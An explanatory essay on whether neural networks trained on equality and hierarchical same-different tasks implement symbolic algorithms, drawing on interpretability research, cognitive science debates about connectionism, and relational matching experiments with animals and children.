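# Do neural networks that solve relational reasoning tasks implement symbolic algorithms?

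## The equality tasks and the question they raise

Relational reasoning is reasoning about how things relate to one another, whatever the things are. A child who sees that two coins match, and later that two unfamiliar leaves match, has applied one relation to very different objects. Psychologists have studied this ability mostly through equality, or sameness, because the relation is simple, common and applicable to any objects. Some of them hold that success requires a mental symbol for "same" that rules can combine with other symbols. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, start training without such symbols but still learn to judge sameness, even for objects that never appeared in their training. A trained network might do this by carrying out the step-by-step procedure that psychologists propose for people, or it might reach the same answers without those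 steps.

### Three tasks

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on three tasks that psychologists had already given, in some form, to animals and children.

The basic equality task is to judge whether two objects, x and y, are the same or different. Each object has one fixed code, and two objects are the same only if their codes match exactly. The task leaves out the harder problem of whether two photographs of one apple count as the same thing.

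In the sequential task, the learner sees sequences with the pattern ABA: one item, then a different item, then the first again. At test, it receives a new item x and must continue with a different item y and then x again. Training includes only correct sequences, so the learner is never told that ABB is wrong. The 2020 experiments used 20 items, which gave 380 training sequences, one for every ordered pair of different items.

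The hierarchical equality task, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983, involves a relation between relations. Given objects w, x, y and z, the learner judges whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation:

(w = x) = (y = z)

The outer equals sign compares two truth values, and the inner ones compare objects. For the input (A, A, B, B), w = x and y = z are both true, so the two truth values are equal and the answer is true. For (A, B, C, D), both inner comparisons are false, so the truth values are again equal and the answer is still true. For (A, B, C, C), the first comparison is false and the second is true, so the answer is false.

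Most experiments with living subjects use a choice version called relational match-to-sample (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). The subject sees a sample, say two diamonds, and has to choose a pair of smiling faces over a pair with one smiling face and one frowning face. The correct pair looks nothing like the sample and matches it only in the relation between its objects, which here is sameness.

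The hierarchical task matters most for what follows because it has an obvious intermediate step. A method for solving it would probably start with the two inner comparisons. The basic task has much less intermediate computation to look for.

### What a feed-forward network does

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another in a fixed series of stages. Each object enters as its own list of numbers, often a random one, and the lists for all the objects sit end to end to form the input. The next stage is a hidden layer, a set of numbers that the network computes between input and output. To get each of these numbers, the network multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU:

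ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like ReLU, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums. Further hidden layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's output. The last stage produces one score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The network outputs the more probable answer.

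A very small network can do the basic equality task. The 2020 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives suitable weights for objects with two numbers each, a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂). The hidden layer holds four numbers:

max(0, a₁ − b₁), max(0, a₂ − b₂), max(0, b₁ − a₁), max(0, b₂ − a₂)

The score for "different" is the sum of the four hidden numbers, and the score for "same" is fixed at zero. If the objects are identical, all four hidden numbers are zero, the two scores tie, and softmax gives 0.5 for each. If the objects differ in either coordinate, at least one hidden number is positive, so "different" scores higher. For (−0.45, −0.55) and (0.78, −0.83), the hidden layer is (0, 0.28, 1.23, 0), the sum is 1.51, and "different" gets a probability of about 0.82. A tie is therefore read as "same" and any other result as "different". The weights are the same for every pair of objects.

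A person chose those weights, whereas ordinary training sets them automatically, starting from random values. The network processes labelled examples, and a measure of error compares its probabilities with the right answers. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. This cycle repeats many times. The training labels give the right answers but no information about how to get them.

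In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) obtained a network this way, with three ReLU layers, that solves the hierarchical task. Geiger's programming tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, repeats this with four numbers per object, sixteen numbers in each hidden layer and about a million training examples. Its trained network correctly answers nearly all of 10,000 test inputs built from new random objects.

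### One function, three algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. The function for the hierarchical task gives true for (A, A, B, B), true for (A, B, C, D) and false for (A, B, C, C). Listing the output for every possible input describes the function completely, but does not show how to compute it. An algorithm adds the intermediate steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as one hypothesis about how to solve it, with inner variables whose values depend on earlier ones and are used to compute later ones.

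They test three such hypotheses for the hierarchical task, the same three that the 2023 alignment study had used.

- The two-relations algorithm computes w = x and stores the result, computes y = z and stores that result, and then compares the two.
- The first-relation procedure computes and stores w = x only. Its final step takes that stored value together with y and z and produces the answer.
- The first-object procedure stores a copy of w. Its final step does all the comparing.

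| Input | Two-relations algorithm stores | First-relation procedure stores | First-object procedure stores | Answer of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, B) | true, true | true | A | true |
| (A, B, C, D) | false, false | false | A | true |
| (A, B, C, C) | false, true | false | A | false |

The last column would be the same for all three procedures on any input. Testing a network on new objects can reveal that it simply memorised its training examples, because a memorised list and the equality function give different answers on new objects. But a researcher could test a network on a billion new inputs, find no errors, and still learn nothing about which of the three procedures it uses, if it uses any of them.

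The two procedures can give different answers if someone changes a stored value partway through. For the input (B, B, C, D), the correct answer is false. If someone replaces what the two-relations algorithm has stored about the first pair with what it would have stored on (A, A, C, D), the answer stays false, because both first pairs match and the stored value is "true" either way. The same replacement in the first-object procedure changes the stored copy of B to a copy of A. The final step then finds that A differs from the second object, which is still B, and that C differs from D, so the answer changes to true.

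The first-relation procedure would behave like the two-relations algorithm in this case. It is best thought of as a less detailed version of that algorithm, since a system that stores both relations also stores the first. It has no stored value for y = z that someone could change separately.

### What the question is

Put loosely, the question is whether a trained network uses the symbolic algorithm or only behaves as if it did. This wording can mislead, because a network that only behaves as if it used the algorithm still computes its output somehow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a trained network, because its weights and operations fully account for everything it does.

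To implement an algorithm, a network must have internal states that play the roles of the algorithm's steps. For the two-relations algorithm, one state must distinguish "w and x are the same" from "w and x are different", whichever objects they are, and another must do the same for y and z. The rest of the network must then use these two states as the algorithm's last step uses its two truth values. A network that meets both conditions implements the algorithm, while one that doesn't only computes the same function. The question is whether a given trained network meets them.

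A circuit in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows why the condition about use is needed. One unit computes w = x. Another computes the complete answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that second unit. The first unit is correct on every input but has no effect on the output. A researcher who searched the circuit for a signal that tracks w = x would find a perfect one, yet few people would say that the circuit solves the task by comparing two relations.

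Nor does the question ask whether a network *could* implement the algorithm. Geiger settles that in the tutorial with a network whose weights he set by hand. Half of its first hidden layer holds the differences between w and x, and the other half holds the differences between y and z. Write p for the total size of the first set and q for that of the second, so that p is zero exactly when w = x, and q is zero exactly when y = z. The later layers compute

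|p − q| − 0.999999 (p + q)

and the network outputs "false" when this number is above zero. If both pairs match, p and q are zero and so is the result. If exactly one pair match, the result is a tiny positive number. If neither do, it is negative, except in the freak case where one difference is about two million times larger than the other, or more. The network has no component labelled "equals" and stores no truth values, only sizes. But the distinction between zero and not zero does the work that true and false do in the algorithm, and that is enough for the role. Gradient descent has no reason to prefer weights as tidy as these, so what a trained network does remains an empirical matter, and researchers have to search its hidden layers to find out.

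### Why the answer matters

Geiger and colleagues open their 2023 alignment study with the strong claim that if a symbolic algorithm faithfully explains a network, it can provide guarantees about how the network will behave. But the three procedures give identical answers on every input, so it is not obvious how knowing which one a network follows could help predict its answers.

Researchers see only a sample of a network's answers, and knowing its algorithm could help them predict where it will fail on other inputs, which they often cannot do from past answers alone. Suppose that a network follows the two-relations algorithm but wrongly registers two nearly identical objects, y and z, as the same. The error should then appear whatever the first pair is, because the same faulty value enters the final comparison each time. A network that computes its answer in a single step, without separating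 the two relations, need not fail so consistently.

The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a version with a child who has solved the hierarchical task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child follows the two-relations algorithm, arrows should be able to replace the faces without the child learning anything new about the task itself. If the child fails, the natural conclusion is that the inner state represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. The prediction depends on the arrows leading to the same inner state that the faces did, which the algorithm alone does not ensure.

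Some experimental support comes from language models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct after the conditions of a task had changed. Their most successful method transplants the internal state that should carry a key intermediate value into the model's runs on other inputs, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. When the currency format was changed, which does not affect the comparison, the method scored 0.856 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. The method did best in eight of the ten changed conditions and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier approaches.

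None of their tasks is an equality task. The method predicts only whether an answer is correct, not everything a model will do, and it needs a good account of the algorithm first. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where researchers know little about how the model gets its answers, the method scored 0.785 under ordinary conditions, slightly below the 0.810 scored by using the model's confidence as the predictor.

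## What would make a network's computation symbolic

Psychologists knew that different procedures can give the same answers long before researchers could inspect trained networks. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that they distinguish three kinds of description. The first states what function a system computes and why that function suits its task. The second gives the system's representations and the procedure it applies to them. The third describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In the hierarchical equality task, the two-relations algorithm is one candidate for the procedure, and the network's weights and sums stand in for the physical parts.

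Varma (2014) points out in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a parallel scheme, with physical, symbolic and semantic levels. Pylyshyn illustrates them with a calculator in his 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*. If the calculator's printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large numbers as fast as small ones, the explanation lies in its algorithm. To prove that its outputs are logarithms, someone has to describe the machine in terms of the numbers its codes stand for.

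### Same answers, same procedure

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. These terms come from *Constraining Functional Architecture* (Pylyshyn, 1984), a chapter on how psychologists could choose between models of the mind. The three procedures for the hierarchical task are weakly equivalent, but each uses a different algorithm. Pylyshyn wanted psychological models to be strongly equivalent to the minds they describe. Some of his contemporaries thought this impossible in principle, because psychologists have only behaviour as evidence.

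He replied that a subject's answers and reaction times are different kinds of behaviour. A model has to produce the answers, while the reaction times are clues to how the subject produces them. A model that simply printed an answer and a predicted time would fit the data without explaining how the subject reached the answer. A good model should reach the answer in a number of steps that rises and falls with the measured times.

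Pylyshyn turned this idea into a test called complexity equivalence. Two programs pass it if the work they do varies with the input in the same way. For example, hash coding finds an entry in a table in roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. When a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols along a tape, imitates the same lookup, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of entries. Pylyshyn would therefore not count the two as strongly equivalent, even though they give the same answers.

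Passing the test is necessary for strong equivalence but, as Pylyshyn says, not sufficient. The test is almost no help for equality tasks. It lets a fixed sequence of steps without branches or loops count as one step. The two-relations algorithm is a fixed sequence of three comparisons, so it is complexity-equivalent to a single operation that maps the four objects directly to the answer. A feed-forward network also sends every input through the same layers and does the same amount of computation each time, so timing it would not show which procedure it follows.

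Pylyshyn's other kind of evidence, signs of an intermediate state, is more promising. Such a sign, for example a remark from someone thinking aloud, shows that a process has smaller steps. The absence of signs shows little, since people leave things out. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on the same problem, concludes that research into mental procedures must be done together with research into the brain processes that realise them. Researchers can record all of an artificial network's internal activity, but they still need a rule for deciding when the recorded numbers amount to a step of an algorithm.

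### Parts that match steps

The standard rule is that a network implements an algorithm when it has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. The philosopher John Morrison tests this rule in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024), an abstract for a computational neuroscience conference. He imagines a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two, which is 2x + 2, or add one and then double, which is 2(x + 1). Under the standard rule, it implements the first algorithm only if some part of it holds 2x, and the second only if some part holds x + 1.

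Morrison objects that researchers applying the rule had found matching parts for only a few tasks in a few networks, perhaps because most networks have none. A network's outputs don't show which recipe it uses either, since both recipes give the same result for every number. He therefore proposes to define a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other mappings.

He reasons by counting how many numbers in the formula have to change. Going from 2x + 2 to 4x + 2 changes one number, and going to 4x + 4 changes two. Starting from 2(x + 1), the counts are reversed. 4x + 4 is 4(x + 1), which takes one change, while 4x + 2 is 4(x + ½), which takes two. A network that had memorised its four answers would have to change all four in either case.

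Morrison trained two networks with the same layout and different starting weights on the original mapping until their error was small. He then trained them further on six new mappings. The first network was faster on 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, while the second was faster on 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. He concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse holds for the second.

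The experiment is clever and suggests that networks with the same design and task can differ in a way their answers do not show. But defining a network's algorithm by its learning speed makes the algorithm depend on the network's learning rule, an odd consequence that Morrison partly accepts. Two copies of a network with identical weights pass through identical states on every input. If one copy is due to be trained further by a different method, the definition can assign the copies different algorithms, even though they get their present answers in the same way. Learning speed seems better suited to being evidence about a network's algorithm than to defining it.

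The arithmetic example is also an unusually hard case for the standard rule. Subtracting one from x + 1 and doubling gives 2x, so which of the two values a part "holds" depends on the units in which someone reads it. Changing the stored value doesn't distinguish the recipes either. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher overwrites the intermediate value with the one that belongs to input 4. The first recipe then adds two to 8, the second doubles 5, and both return 10. Both intermediate values preserve all the information about x, so every such swap produces the answer for the other input, whichever recipe is running.

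The two-relations algorithm differs because its intermediate values lose information. When it stores "true" for w = x, that value doesn't record which objects matched, and no change of units can recover them. Overwriting a stored value can therefore distinguish this algorithm from the first-object procedure, which keeps a copy of w. So the failure to tell 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1) by their parts is no reason to abandon the standard rule for equality. Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the rule precise by comparing the effects of changes to the network with those of changes to the algorithm.

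### The dilemma of 1988

Finding the two-relations algorithm in a network would not settle whether the network is symbolic, and people have long disputed what that word means. Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor made the best-known attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defend what they call Classical models. In these models, complex representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Mental processes also depend on this structure. For example, a rule that takes "P and Q" to "P" works for any P and Q, however long.

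Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two machines that infer A from A&B. One is a network in which activity in a node labeled "A&B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". The labels are for the reader, and changing them would not affect how the network runs. The other is a Classical machine with the expression "A&B" on a tape. "A" is part of that expression, and the machine writes "A" because of the expression's form. A system that contained symbolic expressions but ran without regard to their structure would not count as Classical.

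Their case against networks has roughly this shape:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but no native speaker is like that.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements.
3. A network either has representations with such parts, and processes that respond to them, or it does not.
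4. If it does not, nothing about it prevents it from having one thought without the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained.
5. If it does, it is running a Classical system. The network then explains how a brain might realise the symbols, much as electronics explains how a computer runs a program, and it offers no new theory of thinking.

Philosophers usually call this a dilemma, as Mark Rowlands does in *Connectionism and the language of thought*, but Fodor and Pylyshyn end with four options. Connectionists could go without structured representations, or accept that networks are an implementation. They could combine structured representations with associative processes, which Fodor and Pylyshyn think hopeless. Or they could claim that networks account for only some mental processes, such as statistical inference.

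The first premise is less secure than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, at least as a claim about what people do. Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, points to tests in which adults learned something new and then followed the systematic pattern perhaps only 70 to 90% of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that limits of memory and attention interfere with an underlying systematic ability. They argue this way about sentences that people find hard to parse. This reply is fair, but it makes the premise hard to test, because any failure can be attributed to those limits.

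Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object instead to the picture of networks as unstructured. They argue that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the two sides' main disagreement. This objection doesn't affect the fifth step, which concerns networks that do have the structure.

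For the equality tasks, the fifth step is hardly a threat. "Mere implementation" may disappoint someone who hoped that networks would replace the symbolic theory of mind, but it is one possible answer to the question of how a given network judges two pairs. It is also an informative answer, since nothing in the training told the network which steps to use. Fodor and Pylyshyn say they have no objection to networks in this role. They also require less than many of their critics assumed. The data on which a Classical machine's rules operate must be explicit, but the rules need not be stored anywhere, because the whole program can be built into the wiring. So a network could encode the two-relations procedure in its weights, without anything that looks like a written rule, as long as the two truth values exist as states and the network uses them to reach its judgment.

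### Symbols as an approximation

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) rejects the choice between saying that a network has no symbols and saying that it merely implements a symbolic system. He holds that what a traditional model represents with one symbol is typically spread over many units of a network. He calls the activities of the individual units subsymbols. In his account, the network does numerical calculations on subsymbols and never handles the symbol as a whole.

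Smolensky grants that, at a higher level, hard rules may describe what such a system can do under ideal conditions. Its actual behaviour will typically depart from those rules, because the network works by satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once rather than by applying rules. On this view, a symbolic algorithm can describe a network well without being the algorithm it runs.

Geiger's hand-set network is a small example, because it fails when the difference within one pair is millions of times larger than the difference within the other. Suppose the difference q between y and z is 0.0000001. If w and x match, their difference p is 0 and the network correctly outputs "false", which means it has treated y and z as different. If p is 1 instead, the network wrongly outputs "false" again, which would make sense only if y and z were the same.

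A single pair of objects therefore counts as different beside one pair and as the same beside another. The two-relations algorithm cannot reproduce this, because what it stores about y and z cannot depend on w and x. The algorithm describes the network perfectly on ordinary inputs but fails on extreme ones, and only the sizes p and q explain where it fails. Researchers who say that a trained network implements the algorithm therefore need to specify which inputs they mean and how much deviation they will accept. Smolensky's position is a reason for caution about that deviation, but the search for the algorithm is still worthwhile, because an approximate description can still be much closer to the truth than its rivals.

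In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus classified connectionist theories by the role symbols play in them. Eliminative connectionism tries to explain thought with networks that contain nothing corresponding to symbols or to rules over variables. Implementational connectionism holds that brains use networks to realise symbols and such rules. Marcus argued that the mind manipulates symbols, partly on the grounds that standard networks could not extend equality to new objects. He and his colleagues concluded that networks need symbolic operators as basic components, which Geiger and colleagues reject in their 2020 paper.

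The distinction works well for theories but less well for trained networks. A designer can follow an eliminative theory and start with random weights and no symbolic components, but training may then produce states that behave like the truth values of an algorithm. The trained network would be implementational even though its design was eliminative, and nobody could tell this from the design alone.

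### What a symbol has to be

Much of the disagreement comes from writers requiring different things of a symbol. The table compares the two-relations algorithm with five common requirements.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Does the two-relations algorithm need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A discrete value | The symbolic approach as Smolensky describes it | Yes, each stored result is true or false |
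| Independence from the particular objects | Marcus | Yes, "true" is the same value for any matching pair |
| Binding to variables | Marcus; Fodor and Pylyshyn | Only to four fixed positions |
| Reuse in new combinations | Fodor and Pylyshyn | No |
| A causal role | Fodor and Pylyshyn | Yes, the answer has to depend on the stored results |

A discrete value does not require discrete hardware, as the zero and non-zero sizes in the hand-set network showed.

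Binding is generally harder than it is in the equality networks. A rule about any P and Q needs a way to let P stand for different things at different times. In the equality networks, w always arrives at the same input positions, so fixed wiring is enough.

A network could implement the two-relations algorithm completely and still lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain in 1988. The formula (w = x) = (y = z) contains three equals signs, but a network can compute each of them with separate weights, as the hand-set network does. Damage to the weights that compare w with x would then leave the comparison of y with z intact, whereas a system that used one "same" operation for every comparison would lose both if that operation were damaged. The algorithm also provides no way to put its answer into a longer formula, such as one that tests whether two judgements of this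 kind agree. Finding the algorithm would show that a network has discrete, object-independent states that determine its answers, but not that it has a language of thought.

### Behaviour instead of machinery

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for symbols inside a system. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Adam Santoro, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue that something is a symbol only because an interpreter takes it to stand for something, by a convention that could have been different. They care whether a system can take part in such conventions by learning, inventing and revising them, and they don't treat symbolic machinery inside the system as the aim or the test.

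Lampinen has since restated part of this view, arguing that people learn symbol manipulation in the Classical sense through effort rather than having it innately. He argues that they do much of it outside their heads, for instance with written equations, and internalise an approximation through practice. He describes an early study of his in which people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored near chance on formal questions about the general rules. He also cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

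The group theory result counts against the idea that people have an innate capacity for formal reasoning. It is less relevant to simple thoughts like the one about John and the girl, which Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on. The Olympiad comparison is suggestive, but the two systems also differ by a year of general progress. A model that reasons in ordinary language might still carry out a small symbolic algorithm internally when it compares two pairs of objects. Behaviour cannot rule this out, for the same reason that it cannot distinguish the three procedures.

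Geiger and colleagues caution that calling their networks symbolic may confuse the original debate, which was about whether networks need symbolic operators as built-in components. Their networks had none, and the group described them as "non-symbolic" in the title of the 2020 paper. They also argue against inferring symbols in the mind from success on equality tasks. Newborn babies are sensitive to sameness and bees can learn it, so that inference would imply that nearly every creature has symbols, and it would leave unexplained why some of these tasks are so much harder than others.

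In 2023, Geiger and another group of colleagues searched for a symbolic algorithm inside a network that had learned the hierarchical task. A network called "non-symbolic" could still contain one, because the term describes what the designers built into the network, and any symbolic algorithm would have come from training.

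## Same-different tests in animals and children

Psychologists spent decades testing whether animals and young children can tell that two pairs show the same relation. Nearly all their evidence consists of the subjects' choices, because they could not record everything that happened inside a subject, as researchers can with an artificial network. Some still took a run of correct choices as a sign that the subject was using mental symbols.

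### How a trial runs

In the simplest test, match-to-sample, an animal sees a sample, perhaps a circle on some trials and a vertical line on others. The animal responds to the sample, for instance by pecking. Two more stimuli then appear, one on each side, and the animal gets food for choosing the one that matches the sample.

An animal can match stimuli correctly with no idea of sameness, as *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* explains. With two stimuli, A and B, and the sample in the middle, there are four possible rows: AAB, BBA, BAA and ABB. The animal can learn by rote that AAB and BBA mean "left" and that BAA and ABB mean "right". With n stimuli there are 2n(n − 1) rows, or 180 for ten stimuli, so rote learning soon becomes a lot of work. It also doesn't help with stimuli the animal has never seen, so psychologists care most about how animals choose when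 the stimuli are new.

Relational match-to-sample uses a pair of stimuli wherever ordinary match-to-sample uses a single stimulus. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is CD, the correct choice is EF and the wrong one is BB.

Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, ran this test with two hooded crows, using a plastic tray and mealworms. Out of the bird's sight, the experimenter covered two cups with cards, each showing a pair of shapes, and laid the sample card between them. The crow could look at the three cards for two or three seconds before the tray came close enough for it to uncover a cup. An opaque screen hid the bird and the experimenter from each other, so the experimenter could not accidentally reveal the answer.

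On the relational trials both cups held food, so the reward gave the animal no hint about which choices were right. A high score reflects something the animal already knew or tended to do before the test. If only correct choices had earned food, the animal could have learned the task during the trials, and a high score would show what it can learn.

In a choice trial, the subject sees three pairs of objects and picks a side, whereas the network receives two pairs and outputs true or false. In their 2020 experiments, Geiger and colleagues balanced the inputs across the four possible cases (both pairs same, both different, and the two mixed cases), so a network that ignored one of the pairs would score 50%. The network also received the correct label for every training example, which corresponds to giving a subject food only for correct choices.

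In a choice trial, a subject can pick whichever pair is more like the sample, and that likeness can be a matter of degree. This is easier than the network's task, which the subject could also use to solve the trial by judging whether the left-hand pair matches the sample and choosing the right-hand pair if it doesn't. The network is given only one pair to compare with the sample, so it needs a boundary between true and false.

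### Chimpanzees, baboons and crows

David Premack worked with chimpanzees that had learned an artificial language with pieces of plastic for words. In *The codes of man and beasts*, Premack (1983) reported that this training seemed to make chimpanzees better at analogies and at matching proportions between objects that looked nothing alike, but no better at working out where things were. He proposed that an animal can represent items in space with a code made of images, but needs a more abstract code to judge relations between relations. He thought language training could help a species use the abstract code only if the species already had it.

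Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that three chimpanzees with no language training matched relations as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee who had been through language training and had solved analogy problems before. The three had learned to use tokens, including tokens for numbers. The paper attributes their success to experience with arbitrary tokens that were consistently paired with abstract relations, rather than to language training.

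*Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (Christie and Gentner, 2014) reports that all four of these animals reached 75% correct, in as few as 32 relational trials, even though every choice earned a reward. A fifth chimpanzee, which had no token training, had not reached 75% after well over a hundred trials. The contrast is large, but the comparison group is a single chimpanzee, so anything unusual about that animal would look like an effect of lacking token training.

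Baboons without symbol training have also passed. Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, gave the task to 29 baboons, and six learned it. Five of the six could then do it with new shapes, even when the wrong pair shared a shape with the sample. For example, if the sample was two triangles, they would choose two squares over a triangle and a circle.

The training was very long. The baboons worked when they liked, in boxes they could enter from their enclosure, and earned food only for correct choices. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, one baboon took 179 sets of 100 trials to reach the 80% criterion, then 39 sets when it relearned the tasks a year later. Another went from 154 sets to 17.

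The crows needed nothing like this. Smirnova's group first taught them to match stimuli by colour, shape and number of items, and the birds then matched by size without being taught. The crows next did eight sessions each for size, shape and colour. Each session mixed 12 relational trials with 36 identity trials, in which one option physically matched the sample.

One crow chose correctly on 73% of the relational trials for size, 74% for shape and 61% for colour. The other scored 76%, 77% and 72%. Neither improved over the sessions, and the two birds already averaged 78% in the first session of each phase. These first sessions are the best evidence that the crows had the ability before testing, because later success could reflect learning from the identity trials, which did reward correct choices and in which the physical match was also the relational match. *Analogical reasoning in amazons*,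 by Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, reports the same spontaneous success in parrots.

Geiger and colleagues cite 2001 experiments by Martin Giurfa and others as evidence that bees can learn an abstract identity relation from a small set of training trials. But those bees had to match one stimulus with another, which is close to the basic equality task, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a bee could compare two pairs.

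### Why reviews give different lists of species

Published accounts of which species can match relations conflict. Flemming, in *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates*, describes a long-dominant view that apes, including humans, can do so and monkeys cannot. Christie and Gentner write that pigeons and even monkeys fail relational matching tests, and that chimpanzees pass only with symbolic training. Geiger and colleagues (2020) first restrict success to great apes with language experience or special training, then list baboons and crows among the species that generalise sameness to new objects. Smirnova and colleagues accept that monkeys have passed, and write that apes have done so with only identity matching as preparation.

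In the original experiments, five baboons solved the task with new shapes, so monkeys can pass it. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* reports that a capuchin monkey also passed. The baboons and the two crows had no symbols for "same" and "different", so symbol training is not necessary to pass.

Of the 29 baboons, 23 did not learn the task, so it would be just as misleading to say simply that baboons can do it. Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a species' ability by its best individuals after thousands of rewarded trials or by what an ordinary individual does unprompted, and more baboon data would not resolve that part.

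The remaining disagreement is about how the animals succeed. Some psychologists hold that only humans represent abstract relations, and that other animals match pairs by features they can see directly. On that view, a baboon could pass every trial without judging sameness.

### Matching by variability

The feature most often proposed is how varied a display looks. Psychologists measure this by entropy:

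H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display made up of shape i. Four identical shapes have an entropy of 0. For AAAB the shares are ¾ and ¼, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.50, or 0.81. Four different shapes have an entropy of 2. An animal that chose the option with the entropy nearest to the sample's would do well at relational match-to-sample without classifying any display as "same" or "different".

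There is good evidence that some animals are sensitive to entropy. In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young trained two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures, and the baboons could also match displays of new pictures. When the experimenters changed the number of pictures, or mixed repeated pictures with different ones, the baboons' choices suggested that entropy played a key part.

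Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Eight baboons that could already match pairs, and eight people, learned to match AAAA with BBBB rather than with CDEF. The baboons took about 400 trials and the people about 35. The experimenters then added mixed samples, which have no correct answer, and offered a choice between an all-same and an all-different display. They rewarded a random 80% of these trials.

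| Sample | Entropy | Option with the nearest entropy | What baboons and people mostly chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | all same | all same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | all same | all different |
| AABB | 1.0 | neither is nearer | all different |
| AABC | 1.5 | all different | all different |
| ABCD | 2.0 | all different | all different |

The AAAB row is the most informative but the least reliable. Both species chose at chance when the odd shape was at one end of the display, and their overall preference for "different" came from displays with the odd shape in the middle. The baboons also chose "different" more often for the more varied mixed samples. Flemming and colleagues acknowledge these effects of position and variety, but conclude that baboons, like people, mainly sort displays into two categories.

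The experiment is evidence against matching by nearest entropy, but a subject could still use entropy with a lower boundary. A subject that treated every display with an entropy above 0.5 as different would make every choice in the last column.

The difficulty is worse with pairs. A pair has only two possible entropies, 0 for AA and 1 for AB, so matching by entropy and matching by sameness lead to the same choice on every trial. They might not even be rival explanations. Geiger's hand-set network implements the two-relations algorithm using only the sizes of differences. An animal that registered the variability of each pair, and used only whether there was any, would be doing much the same.

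*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* notes two general weaknesses of match-to-sample tasks. They require a lot of training, and animals can respond to the variability of the stimuli instead of the relation between them. The existing results for bees could therefore reflect either relational judgment or sensitivity to variability.

### Children and the words for sameness

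If you ask a preschool child "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", a common answer is "duckling". Older children say "cub". Psychologists call this change, from matching objects to matching relations, the relational shift.

Christie and Gentner tested how children do when no matching object is there to distract them. They showed each child a card with two identical shapes, such as two squares, and asked which of two other cards was more like it. One had another identical pair, such as two circles, and the other had two different shapes, such as a circle and a triangle. Each child did eight trials and heard encouragement whatever the choice. Two-year-olds chose the identical pair 55% of the time and three-year-olds 56%, neither reliably better than guessing. Four-year-olds chose it 65% of the time, which was better than chance, though the difference between the ages was not statistically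 significant.

Christie and Gentner gave a new group four practice trials with corrections, in case the younger children had seen the relation but not realised that it was what the experimenter wanted. The practice made no difference, with the two-year-olds scoring 50% and the three-year-olds 56%.

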